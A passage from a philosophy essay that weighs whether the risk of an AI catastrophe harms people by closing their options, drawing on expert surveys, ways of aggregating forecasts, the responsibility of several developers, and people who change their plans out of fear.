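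Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports on a smaller, more recent survey, in which the publication Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in October 2026. More than four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or higher. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that researchers' answers in an earlier large survey ranged from 0% to 100%. The study asked 241 language models the same question. Their agreement with the median researcher adds little independent evidence, since such models learn largely from what people have written.

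Someone who wants a single number has to decide how to combine such answers. Suppose five experts put the chance at 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 30% and 50%. The median is 10% and the mean is about 18%, so these five resemble the real respondents. But the geometric mean, the fifth root of their product, is only about 4%. If an option closes at 5%, it is closed if we use the median or the mean, and open if we use the geometric mean. All three are respectable ways of averaging, so whether the option is open can depend on which one we choose, even when the evidence about AI is the same.

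Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. The AI Impacts respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they gave the same odds of automating every occupation by 2098. The answers are 56 years apart, though the two questions seem to describe much the same event.

Experts also disagree about whether anyone can put a number on the risk. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the death of everyone the most likely outcome. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. With a revolver, people can at least work out the odds by counting the chambers. Given this dispute about AI, a reasonable person might say only that the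 chance is between 1% and 30%, a range that includes most plausible thresholds for when a risk closes off an option. There would then be no answer to whether the nurse's long-term plans are still open to her.

An AI catastrophe may also have been impossible all along. Everyone would then be in Adam's position on the bench when Beth's gun is loaded with a blank. Häggström describes a precedent from the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Physicists had examined beforehand whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They concluded that this was very unlikely but recommended further work, and the test went ahead. We now know that the atmosphere couldn't have ignited. It would be strange to say that the test left a rice farmer in Burma with fewer safe options, but natural to say that the people in charge needed a very good reason to go ahead.

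Disagreement among experts therefore weakens the claim about options more than the demand for justification. Häggström thinks AI developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) takes a similar view of AI with general human-like intelligence, and adds that this doesn't amount to a ban. Oberdiek's rule that people must describe the risks they impose in their gravest form also supports this demand. A company could owe such a justification even if nobody can say which options it has closed.

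The AI Impacts question covers outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future. That would be a far worse loss of autonomy than anything Beth did to Adam, but it doesn't support Oberdiek's account, because the lost autonomy is the harm that the developers are risking. As Bowen's faulty lock suggests, a chance of losing an option later isn't the same as having lost it already.

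### Many developers

No single company creates the whole risk. Häggström warns against applying a figure like Aaronson's 2% to one product at a time, since every new model from every company could then carry that much risk. If each release had a 2% chance of ending humanity, extinction would be more likely than survival after 35 releases.

On the threshold reading, most companies have the same excuse as the first quarry company. If an option closes when the total risk reaches 5%, and each of five companies adds 1.5 percentage points, only the fourth to add its risk closes the option, whereas the graded reading treats all five alike.

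No single car made the old man's road impassable, and Steigleder would say that each driver contributed to the danger without imposing it. But one AI system might be enough to cause a catastrophe, so each AI company seems to impose a risk of its own, like each of five people taking turns to fire a revolver at the same sleeper.

A company might reply that its rivals would build the same system anyway. If so, the nurse would be in as much danger without the company, and by the usual test it has not harmed her. Oberdiek's appeal to what she *could* have done doesn't help, because her options would have been just as unsafe either way. But every company could make the same reply, leaving no one responsible for the danger. The contractualist test handles this better, since the nurse could reasonably reject a principle that lets each company go ahead because the others will. She might also hold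 governments responsible, as the old man could hold the council responsible for the missing crossing.

If the catastrophe comes through misuse, more people share responsibility for it, and the company would be more like someone who leaves explosives in an unlocked shed. In the Cybernews survey, 37.9% of researchers thought the main danger of the next ten years was malicious use, such as cyberattacks or the development of biological weapons.

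### Options that AI might open

AI might also give people new options. If it helped to find a cure for the heart condition in Stefánsson's example, the woman could run a marathon safely. Suppose AI gives her more options than it takes away. If what matters is her total number of options, her autonomy has not been set back, and on Oberdiek's argument nobody has to justify the 1% chance of killing her. That seems wrong, because someone who lays mines in a village's field and then builds a bridge to two better fields still has to justify laying the mines.

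Oberdiek would do better to say that closing an option always needs justification, and that opening other options can be part of that justification. It then matters who gets the new options. A man of eighty with heart failure might gain a great deal from a new treatment and lose very little to a danger that mostly lies after 2050. His granddaughter may never need the treatment and will have to live through the danger, so on a contractualist test she has the stronger objection.

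Aaronson argues that a 2% chance of extinction is worth accepting because many other things threaten humanity and AI might save us from them. The forecasting panel's answers allow a rough check. With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, and the chance of one from AI at 10%. With slow progress, the median expert put the chance of one from AI at 2% and attributed roughly 30% of all catastrophic risk to AI, which suggests a total of about 7%. Medians don't strictly combine in this way, but on these figures the danger from everything other than AI is about 5% in both cases, so the experts don't seem to expect faster AI progress to reduce other dangers much. However, the panel compared fast progress with slow, while Aaronson is comparing advanced AI with none.

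### People who change their plans

The nurse's case is pure only because she knows nothing about the danger, and fewer and fewer people are in her position. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). A Politico poll from the same month, described in Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, found that more than half of adults in each of six countries saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

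The poll doesn't show that anyone has changed their plans. But if a couple decides not to have children because they fear AI, the risk has disrupted their lives and is no longer pure. Their loss is an effect of the risk, like that of the people in Placani's example who stay out of a dangerous area, and we can explain it without Oberdiek's nonmaterial harm. The argument from long-term plans probably gets some of its appeal from cases like this. It is much less striking in the case of the nurse, who has her children anyway and sees them grow up.

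Who is responsible for the couple's loss depends partly on whether the danger is real. If a walker turns back because a sign warns of a trap, the trapper has kept her off the path if the trap exists, and the sign has if it doesn't. So if Hubinger is right, the couple can blame the companies for the children they didn't have. If he is wrong, the warnings are why they didn't have them, although someone who gives a warning in good faith and on reasonable evidence may not be blameworthy for how people respond. The comparison isn't exact, since Hubinger works for one of the companies he is warning about.
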